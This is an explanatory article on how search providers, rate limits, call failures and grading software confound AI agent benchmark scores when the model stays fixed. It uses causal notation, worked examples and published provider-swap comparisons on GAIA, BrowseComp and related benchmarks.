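# Infrastructure confounds in agent benchmarks: how search APIs, rate limits and measuring software change scores when the model stays the same

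## How an agent that searches the web gets its benchmark score

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and the score is usually the share of tasks the agent gets right. Companies and researchers use these scores to rank models, to check whether a new prompt or training method helps, and to choose which model to deploy. Leaderboards list the score next to a model's name, but when an agent answers questions from the web, the score also depends on a search company's index, a service that downloads pages, a rented machine, and the software that marks the answers. A change in any of these between two runs can change the score even if the model stays the same.

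A confound is something other than the thing under test that differs between the two sides of a comparison and affects the result. Suppose a runner wants to know whether new shoes make her faster. She runs a hilly route in the old pair on Monday and a flat route in the new pair on Tuesday, and finishes two minutes faster. She can't tell from her times alone whether the shoes helped, did nothing or slowed her down, because the route changed too. Comparing agents presents the same problem, but many more things can change. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an agent test as a test of a whole system, in which any component can be a confound.

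### The parts of the system

An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool such as web search, reads the result, and then acts again. The model only produces text. The software that runs it, called the harness (many papers say "scaffold"), supplies the prompt, offers the tools, carries out the calls, limits the number of steps and handles errors. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, though leaderboards tend to obscure this.

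The backend is the external service that answers a tool call. For a search tool, it is a search company's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The instrumentation is the software that records the runs, grades them and adds up the results.

### One question, from query to grade

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. People find the questions simple, if tedious. An assistant typically has to look something up, read a file or do a calculation. The questions are divided into three levels by how many steps and tools they need. One of the easiest is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website, and the answer is 90.

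The harness gives the model this question and GAIA's rules for formatting the answer. The model writes a search query, perhaps "H. pylori acne vulgaris clinical trial 2018". On another run it may word the query differently, since models usually choose their words partly at random. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats success on a single GAIA question as probabilistic for this reason, and because the agent chains many steps together on live web results. Two runs can therefore produce different answers even when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

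Next, the harness sends the query to the search API along with settings that the model may never see. One setting is the number of results. Glama's *brave_web_search*, a catalogue entry for a ready-made tool that queries the search engine Brave, gives a range of 1 to 20 and a default of 10. Brave also accepts a country, a language and a "freshness" filter that keeps only recent pages. If a developer left a past-week filter on from an earlier project, the search could easily miss the record of a 2018 trial, and the final score wouldn't show that the filter was the cause.

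The provider then looks the query up in its index, its stored record of the web, and ranks what it finds. Providers differ in both their indexes and their ranking methods. If one provider ranks the NIH page third and another ranks it fifteenth, an agent limited to ten results will see the page only with the first provider. Brave also serves cached results by default, so an agent may receive old results unless its harness is set to request new ones.

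A search engine typically returns a list of titles and links, each with a snippet, a short text that the agent sees before it opens any page. Snippets can contain the answer, and when they don't, the agent uses them to decide which page to open. *Improving web search quality by switching to Brave or Perplexity*, a guide from Unique, a vendor of AI assistants, compares three search engines on the question of which city the Canadian politician John Gilbert Layton grew up in. All three returned the same Wikipedia article. Google's snippet covered his dates and career but ended before the part about where he grew up, while the snippets from Brave and Perplexity both mentioned the correct answer, Hudson. An agent that reads only snippets could answer the question with Brave or Perplexity but would have to guess or give up with Google, even though all three had found the right page.

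Providers also differ in how they produce the text they return. Tavily, which sells search to developers of AI systems, has a "search depth" setting that trades speed against relevance and also determines how the service produces the text for each result. According to skills.sh, Brave's products range from ordinary links with snippets, to page text extracted for a language model, to finished AI answers with citations. A backend that returns finished answers is what Unique calls an agentic search service. It takes an instruction, runs several searches of its own, reads the sources and returns a summary. The provider's system then does some of the work that the benchmark is supposed to test, and the tester can't see it.

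After a search, the model can answer, search again or open a page. To open a page, it normally needs a separate fetch tool, which takes a web address and returns the page's text. This tool is often a different company's service and can fail in its own ways. Some websites block automated readers, and extraction software has to separate the article from the menus and advertisements around it. The harness may also cut the text short to save money. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a stored document collection, showed agents five results per search and only the first 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or a piece of one). For 86.5 percent of questions, the answer appeared within the first 512 tokens of at least one document known to contain it. For the rest, no snippet of these documents contained the answer, however good the search. When building the collection,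 the team dropped 137 questions because at least one supporting page would not download. Some downloads failed because the model that had listed the pages had invented the addresses.

Any of these calls can also fail. A service may take longer than the harness allows, which produces a timeout, or reject the call because the tester has hit a rate limit, a cap on requests in a given period. The harness can then wait and retry, show the model an error message, or return an empty list, which looks to the model just like a search that found nothing. Testers also have to decide how a failure counts in the final score. The research group Epoch AI has used two rules for failed calls to the model itself. In a comparison of companies that host the same models, it retried each question up to three times and then marked any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its public benchmarking hub, it clears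 the errors before it reports a score, except in pathological cases. Both rules are defensible, but they give different scores for the same failures.

The last step is grading. GAIA uses a near-exact match. The expected answer here is "90", and the instructions forbid units and extra words, so an agent that finds the right trial but replies in a full sentence may be marked wrong. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and both the choice of model and the wording of its instructions can affect the score. For example, the official grading rule for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, marks a reply wrong if it commits to the correct answer but mentions that another source disagrees. Unique marked such replies right in tests of its full assistant, and warned readers against comparing its figures with published SimpleQA scores.

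### Three more benchmarks

BrowseComp is the standard test of persistent searching. It has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography, written so that the answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that the original version runs on the live web and warns that its questions and answers increasingly turn up in papers, leaderboards and logs. An agent may therefore find the answer key instead of the evidence, and Epoch AI points out that testers have to keep a list of banned sites up to date to prevent this. That list is another setting that can differ between runs. A full run is also expensive. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cut the benchmark to 120 questions for that reason, while Chen and colleagues kept 830 questions and replaced the web with a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of 100,195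 documents.

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Its Seal-Hard set has 254 questions, including the 111 hardest, which form a set called Seal-0. A language model grades the replies. About a quarter of the answers typically change within a year, so the answer key needs regular updates. The questions were designed to produce messy results in a search engine like Google, which suggests that some of the difficulty depends on the engine. A provider with another index might return cleaner or messier results for the same question.

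Terminal-Bench tests how well agents work at a computer's command line, and it is relevant here mainly because of the machine it runs on. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment where the agent works), a set of automatic tests and a reference solution. The tests check the end result, such as whether the code compiled. Scale Labs, which contributed tasks, stresses that the agent's own account of its work does not affect the result.

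Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has moved to a new major version whenever its maintainers change the tasks, the tools, or the time, processor power or memory that an agent gets. Old scores are then no longer comparable, and everyone has to run their agents again. If only the tests change, stored results just need to be regraded. But a version number can only cover what the maintainers ship. Agents that take Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, have open access to the internet, and the version number doesn't cover the websites they visit or any search service that their harness provides.

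### Why the backend keeps changing

Some changes happen without the tester choosing them. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes a task in version 1.0 of Terminal-Bench that asked the agent to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Search companies also revise their products. Until July 2026, Tavily's "basic" search returned a single summary of each page. It then began returning several relevant passages per page under the same setting name, so a team that ran one model in June and another in August with identical code would have given them different text to read. Brave dates the versions of its API, but uses the latest unless the harness names an older one.

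Testers may also choose to switch search providers because of price and daily quotas. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* allows 100 free queries a day, then charges $5 per 1,000, with a limit of 10,000 a day. Suppose an agent makes 20 searches for each BrowseComp question, a little below what Chen and colleagues saw from strong models on their fixed collection. One pass through the 1,266 questions then takes about 25,000 searches. Comparing two models with three passes each takes about 152,000, which costs roughly $760 and uses more than two weeks of quota. Most laboratories can afford the searches, but the wait is more of a problem and gives a team in a hurry a strong reason to move some of the runs to another provider.

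Sometimes a service that an agent relies on disappears. In 2023, Mialon and colleagues could not keep a stable set of add-ons for GPT-4 while testing it on GAIA, because add-ons changed or vanished from the store. GPT-4's official search tool also disappeared and later came back. They described the resulting score as an estimate of what the model could do with stable tools, rather than an easily reproducible result.

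Since then, Microsoft has also shut down its well-known search APIs, and Google is phasing one out. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search and Bing Custom Search APIs for new and existing customers on 11 August 2025, three months after the announcement. It recommends Grounding with Bing Search instead, which feeds web data to agents on its Azure platform. The replacement costs substantially more, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*. Google has closed its Custom Search JSON API to new customers and will discontinue it for everyone else on 1 January 2027. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* offers these remaining customers Vertex AI Search, which suits searches of up to 50 domains and so can't replace the API in a benchmark that searches the open web. Anyone who needs the whole index has to contact Google, and heise online's *Google is discontinuing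 its free web search index for developers* found no public price.

Withdrawing a search API is worse for a benchmark than raising its price, because earlier tests can no longer be repeated. A team that tested its old model through Bing in early 2025, for example, can't rerun that test today. If it compares that score with a new model's score on another provider, it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the search provider. To separate the two, it can also run the old model through the new provider, as long as somebody still offers the old model.

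## How a backend change can hide or imitate the effect of an intervention

If a team tests its old model through Bing and its new model through another provider, both the model and the backend change between the two scores. Let Y(b,t) be the score an agent would average over many runs with backend b and intervention t, where 0 means the old version and 1 means the new one. The intervention is whatever the team wants to evaluate. Here it is the new model, but it could also be a prompt, a training method or a harness. The team has tested only the old model on the old backend, Y(0,0), and the new model on the new backend, Y(1,1).

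The difference between the two scores is the sum of two effects:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

The first bracket is the intervention's effect on the old backend, which is what the team wanted to know. The second is the backend's effect once the intervention is in place. Both contain Y(0,1), the score of the new model on the old backend, which the team never measured. This term cancels out of the sum, so the two measured scores are consistent with any value of it, and no statistical method can recover it from them alone. If the new score is 3 points higher, the new model may have added 3 points and the backend change nothing, or the model may have added 10 points and the backend change subtracted 7.

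Suppose a team writes a better prompt that would raise its agent's score by 4 points on its own, but in the same month its search provider shuts down and the replacement lowers the score by 7 points. The score falls from 50 to 47 percent, and the team discards a prompt that works. Now suppose the prompt has no effect, but the replacement provider returns fuller snippets that raise the score by 7 points. The score rises from 50 to 57 percent, and the team reports a 7-point gain from the prompt.

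| Invented case | Old prompt, old backend: Y(0,0) | New prompt, old backend: Y(0,1) | Old prompt, new backend: Y(1,0) | New prompt, new backend: Y(1,1) | Apparent effect of prompt | True effect of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gain | 50 | 54 (not run) | 43 (not run) | 47 | −3 | +4 |
| Imitated gain | 50 | 50 (not run) | 57 (not run) | 57 | +7 | 0 |

Either of the missing runs would have exposed the mistake. An imitated gain is probably more harmful than a hidden one, because a team that gets the improvement it hoped for has little reason to look further. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a classic guide to testing teaching methods, thought that false positives did more harm in their field than false negatives because journals published so many findings.

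### When the effect depends on the backend

In both invented cases, the prompt has the same effect on either backend, but the effect of a real intervention may depend on the backend. Suppose a new prompt instructs the agent to open pages before it answers. With a provider that returns short snippets, the new prompt raises the score by 8 points, from 50 to 58. With a provider that returns long extracts, it raises the score by only 1 point, from 57 to 58, because the agent already sees most of what it needs in the extracts.

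The interaction measures this difference:

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

Here it is 58 − 57 − 58 + 50, or −7. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, describe it as the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of the other. If it is zero, the intervention adds the same number of points on both backends. If it isn't, "the effect of the prompt" is an incomplete phrase, like "the price of a flat" without a city. (Conventions vary. Pashley, Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor*, divide the same quantity by two, so they would give −3.5.)

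An interaction also means that there is no single correct way to divide a gain between two changes. Suppose a team changes the prompt and the backend together and its score rises by 8 points. If the prompt change is counted first, it accounts for all 8 points and the backend change for none. If the backend change is counted first, it accounts for 7 points and the prompt change for 1. Both calculations are correct, so the team can't determine the backend's share of the gain even if it has scores for all four combinations of prompt and backend.

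Zhao and Ding allow researchers to weight the two effects differently when averaging them, so the average can estimate the prompt's effect in a particular setting. Equal weights give 4.5 points in this example. If a company expects to send a third of its traffic to the provider with long extracts, weights of two thirds and one third give about 5.7 points, which is a better forecast for that company. A developer who will use only one provider needs the effect on that provider, not the average. These calculations require scores for all four combinations of prompt and provider, and few teams have run such crossed experiments with real search backends.

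### Failed calls

A backend can also change the score by failing. Suppose infrastructure errors, which are failures of a service, network or machine rather than bad decisions by the agent, ruin a share e of the tasks, and the tester marks those tasks wrong. If the agent would otherwise get a share p right, and the errors affect easy and hard tasks equally often, the observed score is (1 − e)p. With p at 60 percent, the score is 58.8 percent when e is 2 percent and 52.8 percent when e is 12 percent. This 6-point gap between two runs of the same agent is large enough to be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

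Errors can distort the measured effect even when they affect an equal share of tasks in both arms (the two sides of the comparison). If errors cause 12 percent of tasks to fail in each arm, a true improvement from 50 to 60 percent shows up as one from 44 to 52.8 percent. The gain shrinks from 10 points to 8.8, but the new agent still gets 1.2 times as many tasks right as the old one. There is therefore an interaction if the team measures the effect in points, but not if it uses ratios. Medical researchers face the same choice, and the guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither scale reveals the mechanism behind an interaction. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* uses the formula above under the name "interaction contrast" and prefers differences to ratios. That seems right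 for benchmarks too, since a point always stands for the same number of tasks.

The assumption that errors affect all tasks equally is less safe. A task that takes more calls gives the backend more chances to fail, and agents tend to make more calls on tasks they fail. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing in Korean contexts with a default limit of ten search calls, most models made more calls on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. (One model, A.X-4.0, did the opposite, perhaps because it gave up early.) Errors would then fall more heavily on tasks the agent would have failed anyway, so (1 − e)p would overstate the drop in score.

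In an invented example, an agent would get 60 of 100 tasks right, but errors wipe out 12 tasks, including 4 it would have got right. Counting the lost tasks as wrong gives a score of 56 percent, which is below the true 60 percent but above the 52.8 percent that the formula predicts. Dropping them gives 56 right answers out of 88, or 63.6 percent, which is too high. Campbell and Stanley discuss the same choice for pupils who miss the lessons that an experiment is testing. They prefer to keep those pupils in the analysis, because removing them from the experimental group alone would leave that group with a larger share of conscientious and healthy pupils. They accept that keeping them makes the lessons look less effective.

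Small failure rates per call also add up over a long run. If each call independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n calls is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 calls and 22.2 percent for 25. Suppose an intervention makes the agent search 25 times instead of 10 and thereby raises its true score from 60 to 66 percent. On a backend that never fails, the team sees a 6-point gain. If both arms instead use a backend with a 1 percent failure rate, and the harness abandons the task at the first failed call, the agent scores 54.3 percent without the intervention and 51.3 percent with it.

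That harness is a worst case, since an agent can meet a failure without losing the task. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent whose harness passes the error to the model and lets it continue. With web access open, three models recovered from every failed call across 199 questions. When the testers blocked web access, the recovery rate fell to 96.5 percent for one model and stayed at 100 percent for the others. An agent that continues after a failure can still get the answer wrong. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports tests of a Qwen model with simulated tool failure rates of zero, 10 and 30 percent. Higher rates consistently lowered its scores, on short and long tasks and at every level of difficulty. Recovery also takes time. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, retries and slow responses use up the same budget as the work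 itself.

Retries help most when failures are independent. In that case, one retry per call would cut a 1 percent failure rate to 0.01 percent, and only about one in 400 runs of 25 calls would include a call that failed twice. Failures caused by rate limits aren't independent. If a provider has cut off a tester for the rest of the minute, a retry one second later fails for the same reason as the original call. An agent that searches more is also more likely to reach the limit, so its failure rate per call can rise with the number of calls. Audits of run logs could show how often this happens.

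### Side effect or confound?

When a new prompt makes an agent search more, the extra searches lead to more failures, which lower its score. These failures have nothing to do with how well the agent reasons, but they are a consequence of the intervention, not a confound. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions of the term, all of which limit it to variables that precede the treatment. The paper adds that the limit could instead exclude anything the treatment causes. Either version rules out the number of searches as a confounder.

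A team should remove a confound, but it should not correct for the number of searches, which the prompt itself changes. Comparing only runs with about ten calls each, for example, would discard part of the prompt's effect, including any benefit of searching more. The lower score is accurate for anyone who runs this agent with the same harness and an equally unreliable provider. It is too low for someone with a better provider, and the team can help those users by reporting how many tasks the provider's failures affected.

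A backend difference between the two arms is a confound if it would still have occurred with a dummy intervention that changed nothing. Suppose the old agent ran on a quiet Sunday and the new one during a partial outage on Monday. The outage would have affected a dummy just as much, so it is a confound. If the new agent has more failures only because it makes more calls, the extra failures are a side effect of the intervention, since a dummy would not have caused them.

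If both agents run at the same time on one account with a shared quota, the new agent's searches can exhaust the quota and make the old agent's calls fail. The old agent's score then depends on what the new agent does, which violates an assumption behind the notation Y(b,t), that the result in one arm doesn't depend on the treatment in the other. The comparison can then make the new agent look better than it is, because its extra searches also lower the old agent's score.

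### Why more repeats don't help

Agents' scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. A 3-point improvement measured with one run per arm may therefore be due to chance.

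Repeating the runs and averaging the scores, as is usually advised, reduces random noise but doesn't remove the bias from a change of backend between the arms, which shifts every repeat in the same direction. In the table's hidden-gain example, the prompt adds 4 points but the comparison shows a 3-point drop. Assume that single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, in line with what Bjarnason and colleagues found. With one run per arm, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.2 points either way, so the team may well dismiss the drop as noise. Ten runs per arm cut the margin to 1.3 points, which makes the result statistically significant but still with the wrong sign. With a hundred runs per arm, the margin is 0.4 points, and the team is very confident that a helpful prompt lowers the score.

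Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for how much repeats can do. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(1/N) × (σ² + μ/R)

where σ² measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and μ measures how much its results vary between runs of the same problem. Repeats shrink only the second term. Tests of 16 models on 99 recent programming problems showed that even unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent, because most problems came out the same way on all five runs. (The first term matters if the team wants to generalise to new problems. If it cares only about these N problems, the variance is μ/(NR), and repeats can shrink it towards zero.)

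The formula has no term for backend differences. It assumes that runs of a problem are independent given the problem, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that provider-side caching or drift would break this assumption. They tested different models on different days over two weeks and sent all the runs as batch jobs in an unknown order. Their checks could not detect drift over time or any link between runs that stayed constant across all five.

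Other ways of reducing noise have the same limitation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons, in which both models answer the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then largely cancels out. The backend's effect cancels out only if both models use the same backend. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that when a language model grades the answers, more samples do not remove its systematic errors.

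A changing backend biases a comparison only when the changes are related to the arms. Suppose that a harness sends each task to one of two search providers at random, with the same odds in both arms, and nobody records which. Pashley and colleagues analyse this kind of experiment, in which researchers randomise one treatment while a second one varies unobserved. In their example, hospitals randomise how surgeons open the abdomen for a Caesarean section, but the surgeons choose how to close the uterus. As long as the hidden choice is independent of the randomised one, the expected difference between the arms is an average of the treatment's effects under the two hidden conditions, weighted by how common each is. The team with two providers would therefore get an unbiased estimate for its particular mix of backends, although hidden switching can make the estimate noisier. If the harness instead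 sent the old agent's tasks to one provider and the new agent's to the other, the measured difference between the agents would include the difference between the providers.

### The same problem in classrooms and laboratories

Campbell and Stanley's list of threats to experiments, written for education researchers in the early 1960s, includes most of these problems. One threat, which they call "history", is an event between two measurements that could explain the change in results. In one of their examples, a 1940 classroom study, students read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, and the news probably changed the students' attitudes more than the reading did. A search company's revision of its ranking between a June run and an August run is the same kind of event. The threat grows with the time between measurements, and it can affect even an experiment with a control group if the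 researchers test everyone in one group before starting on the other. Many agent comparisons are run this way because it's convenient to finish the old model before setting up the new one.

They use "instrumentation" to mean changes in the measuring device or in the people who score the results, such as a spring scale that stretches with use or a teacher who marks the second pile of essays more strictly than the first. In agent testing, the closest equivalent is a change in the software that logs and grades the runs. For example, *MuninAI* leaves error rates out of its reliability table because the definition of a failed web fetch changed between two of the runs. Readers could otherwise have mistaken the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the agent's reliability.

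A search API is part of the measuring device when a team is testing the model, but part of the product when the team is testing a complete product. In the second case, a change of ranking is something that happened to the product between two measurements, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which deals with psychology experiments on language models, uses the term "version-drift confounding" for hidden updates to a model or API between rounds of data collection. The live web also changes. Even with the agent framework fixed, *UniACE* (2026) found outdated snippets, blocked pages and search rankings that no longer matched the benchmark's reference path, though its case studies don't measure how much each one changed the score.

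Campbell and Stanley also separate threats that add to the effect of a treatment from threats that alter it. If a school's excellent staff raise the marks of the experimental and control groups equally, the difference between the groups stays the same. If the staff make the new teaching method work better than it would elsewhere, the result is correct for that school but overstates the method's effect at others. In the notation above, the second case is a non-zero interaction. Testing both agents on one search provider protects against the first kind of threat, but the agent that scores higher there may still score lower than the other on a different provider.

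Genomics laboratories process biological samples in batches, and the readings can shift with the date, the technician, the supply of chemicals or even the ozone in the air. Geneticists call these shifts batch effects. They do the most damage when the batches coincide with the groups a study compares. In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported that patterns of proteins in the blood could identify ovarian cancer, and a commercial test followed. Baggerly and colleagues later showed that the patients' diagnoses were confounded with the dates the laboratory ran their samples. After objections, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test until its makers could validate it further.

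Geneticists have one advantage over people who test agents, because a single sample can yield thousands of readings, and a batch effect often leaves a pattern across them that analysts can detect and partly subtract. A benchmark run yields one headline score, although per-task results and call logs can supply some of the missing detail. In both fields, the date of a run is only a rough stand-in for the real cause, since it doesn't show whether the chemicals or the search index changed. Thousands of readings don't help if the laboratory processed every sample from one group on one day and every sample from the other group on another. The laboratory then has to process new samples, just as a team that changed its model and its search provider together has to make new runs.

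## Swapping the live search provider while the model stays fixed

The simplest new run keeps the same model, prompt, harness and questions and changes only the search API. In the notation above, it measures Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the backend's effect on the score of one agent. Several groups have published provider swaps since 2025. Most found differences of several points, but they disagree about which provider is best. Tavily comes first in one test and second to last in another.

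### A lead that depends on the search API

Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, introduced OpenHands-Versa, an agent that writes code, searches the web and operates a browser. They tested it with three search APIs on GAIA's validation set, the 165 questions whose answers are public, each time using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at temperature zero and a limit of 60 steps. The agent solved 94 questions (56.96 percent) with Brave, 96 (58.18 percent) with Exa and 106 (64.24 percent) with Tavily. The gap between Brave and Tavily was about 7.3 points.

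That gap is large enough to change whether OpenHands-Versa beats its rivals. OWL-roleplaying, the best of the other open-source systems that Soni and colleagues list for the validation set, scored 58.18 percent. OpenHands-Versa beats it by ten questions with Tavily, ties with it with Exa, and loses to it by two questions with Brave. The published comparison uses the Tavily score. The rivals used their own search tools (Magentic-One, for example, searched through Bing), so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from the agent's design. On GAIA's separate test set, OpenHands-Versa led the best rival by 1.33 points, less than a fifth of the gap between Brave and Tavily.

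Chance could still explain that gap, because each score comes from a single run of 165 questions. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) would be

√(0.570 × 0.430/165 + 0.642 × 0.358/165) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 points. The gap is then only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to +18 points. Both runs used the same questions, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise, but it needs the number of questions on which the runs disagreed, and the paper gives only totals. If they disagreed on 36 questions, for example, with Tavily ahead on 24 and Brave on 12, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the result would be borderline. It's suggestive, but a team shouldn't choose a provider on the strength of it.

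Soni and colleagues attribute the gap to what each API returned. Searches made up 40 percent of the agent's tool calls on GAIA. Brave returned snippets of the page's raw text, while Exa and Tavily returned summaries written by a language model, so the agent often didn't need to open the page. But a summary can be wrong. The agent failed a GAIA question that asks who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place named in the Book of Esther, because it trusted an incorrect search summary about the place.

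Tavily also used all the results for each query to write a single answer, which tended to be more accurate than the summaries of single pages. Soni and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for Tavily's lead. Exa's score is consistent with that explanation, since Exa also supplied summaries and gained only two questions over Brave. But they didn't report a run with Tavily's generated answers switched off, so the lead could also come from Tavily's index or from luck.

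### Larger gaps, and reversals between benchmarks

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and services, swaps search APIs on a much larger scale in its Search Index. Each configuration pairs a search API with the same model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort), harness, page-reading tool and grader. The agent has up to 25 turns per task and sees up to ten results per search. The harness retries failed search calls and filters out known leaks of the answers.

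The index is the unweighted average of three scores. The first is the F1 score on DeepSearchQA, a set of broad research questions, many of which have a list of items as the answer. F1 gives partial credit but penalises both missing and wrong items. The other two are accuracy on a hard subset of BrowseComp and on AA-Omniscience, a private set of factual questions.

At its launch on 18 August 2026, the index covered 11 configurations from seven companies. They scored between 65 and 75, and the model without search scored 33. (The baseline gave the model a single call, so the gain from search also includes the benefit of working in steps.) The three benchmarks had wider ranges than the average:

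| Benchmark | Tasks | No search | Lowest with search | Highest with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | 45 | 62 (Brave) | 81 (Parallel, advanced) |
| BrowseComp, hard subset | 200 | 17 | 59 (Tavily) | 77 (Parallel, advanced) |
| AA-Omniscience | 600 | 38 | 56 (Parallel, turbo) | 73 (Firecrawl) |

Each configuration ran only once per task, but with this many tasks chance can't account for the ranges in scores. If the runs are independent, the gap between the lowest and highest scores is about four standard errors on BrowseComp, six on AA-Omniscience and nine on DeepSearchQA. Eleven identical services would also show some spread, but not that much. The index is less useful for ranking the leaders, because the top four configurations scored 75, 74, 73 and 73, and the standard error of a difference between two index scores is about 2 points.

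The ranking of providers also changes between benchmarks. Tavily beat Brave by 74 to 62 on DeepSearchQA but lost to it by 59 to 67 on BrowseComp. They were a point apart on AA-Omniscience, and their index scores, 66 and 65, don't show how much they differ on the other two benchmarks. Parallel's turbo setting came second of the eleven on BrowseComp and last on AA-Omniscience. If a team tested an old model through Brave and a new one through Tavily, the change of provider could raise the new model's score by 12 points on DeepSearchQA or lower it by 8 on BrowseComp.

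The agent also behaves differently with different providers. With Parallel's turbo setting, it made 13.6 searches per task, compared with 9.0 on basic. With the advanced setting, it used about 169,000 tokens per task, half as many as on basic. An agent can therefore make up for weaker results by searching more, within the harness's limits. Artificial Analysis scores a task zero if the agent uses all 25 turns without submitting an answer, so a lower turn limit would probably widen the gaps between providers.

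### The provider's name is not enough

Some of the largest differences are between products of the same company. Brave's ordinary web search scored 65 at launch. Its "LLM context" product, which supplies text meant for language models and was added to the index by the end of August, scored 75. That 10-point gap is as large as the one between the best and worst configurations at launch. You.com's standard search scored 68 and its "highlights" version 74, while Parallel's turbo, basic and advanced settings scored 67, 73 and 75. A paper that reports only that its agent "searched with Brave" therefore omits a choice that can change the score by 10 points.

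Scores under the same name also change over time. The top score on Artificial Analysis's live leaderboard rose from 83 to 86 in the eight days to 27 November 2026. On that date, the leaderboard listed 18 configurations with search, scoring from 68 to 86, while the model without search still scored 33. Scores with search now ranged from 67 to 90 on DeepSearchQA, 63 to 94 on BrowseComp, and 65 to 74 on AA-Omniscience. The newer board also includes OpenAI's built-in search, which runs in a single call outside the shared harness, so comparing it with the others doesn't isolate the search provider.

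*Best AI search for agents* (2026), published by Parallel, reports that the index score for Parallel's advanced setting rose from 75 in August to 83 in November, while the score for its fast setting rose from 73 to 82. Parallel has an interest in reporting these gains, but it is quoting the index, and the 83 matches a row on the leaderboard.

It isn't clear that Parallel's web index improved, though. At launch, Artificial Analysis described a search tool that passed the agent's query to the provider. Its current method lets the agent send Parallel's advanced and fast settings up to three queries at once, along with a statement of what it is trying to find. Some or all of the gain may come from this richer request. Artificial Analysis seems to have kept old runs for other entries. Perplexity's medium setting, for example, had identical scores and search costs in the snapshots of 31 August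 and 22 September. The leaderboard therefore compares services measured at different times, and some of them have probably changed since.

### Opening pages closes part of the gap

The effect of a provider also depends on what the harness lets the agent do with the results. Unique, which sells the assistant it tested, measured the same search engines with and without letting the agent open pages. Its first test sent each of 300 SimpleQA questions, unchanged, as a single query to Google, Brave and Perplexity. GPT-5.4 then had to answer from the titles and snippets alone, or reply that it didn't know. It got 94.3 percent right with Perplexity, 88.0 percent with Brave, 59.3 percent with Google and 31.3 percent with no search.

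Most of Google's shortfall came from missing information. With Google's snippets, the model declined to answer 98 questions and answered only 24 incorrectly. Those snippets averaged 157 characters. Perplexity's averaged 235 and led to better results than Brave's, which averaged 1,175. The choice of text therefore seems to matter more than its length.

In the second test, the full assistant could write its own queries, search again and open pages through a fixed page-reading service. When the harness made it read pages before answering, it scored 88.0 percent with Google, and its best results with Brave and Perplexity were 94.3 and 93.3 percent. This narrowed the 35-point spread to about 6 points. When the assistant could decide whether to open pages, it scored 82.0 percent with Google and between 92 and 95 percent with the other two. It opened around five times as many pages with Google as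 with Brave, but often answered from thin snippets when it should have read further.

The same change of search engine changed scores by 35 points, 6 points or at least 10 points, depending on the harness. This is the kind of interaction described in the previous section, with the harness in place of the prompt. It also means you can't use a snippet test to predict how a provider will affect a complete agent. Unique itself treats the snippet-only differences as an upper bound for its product.

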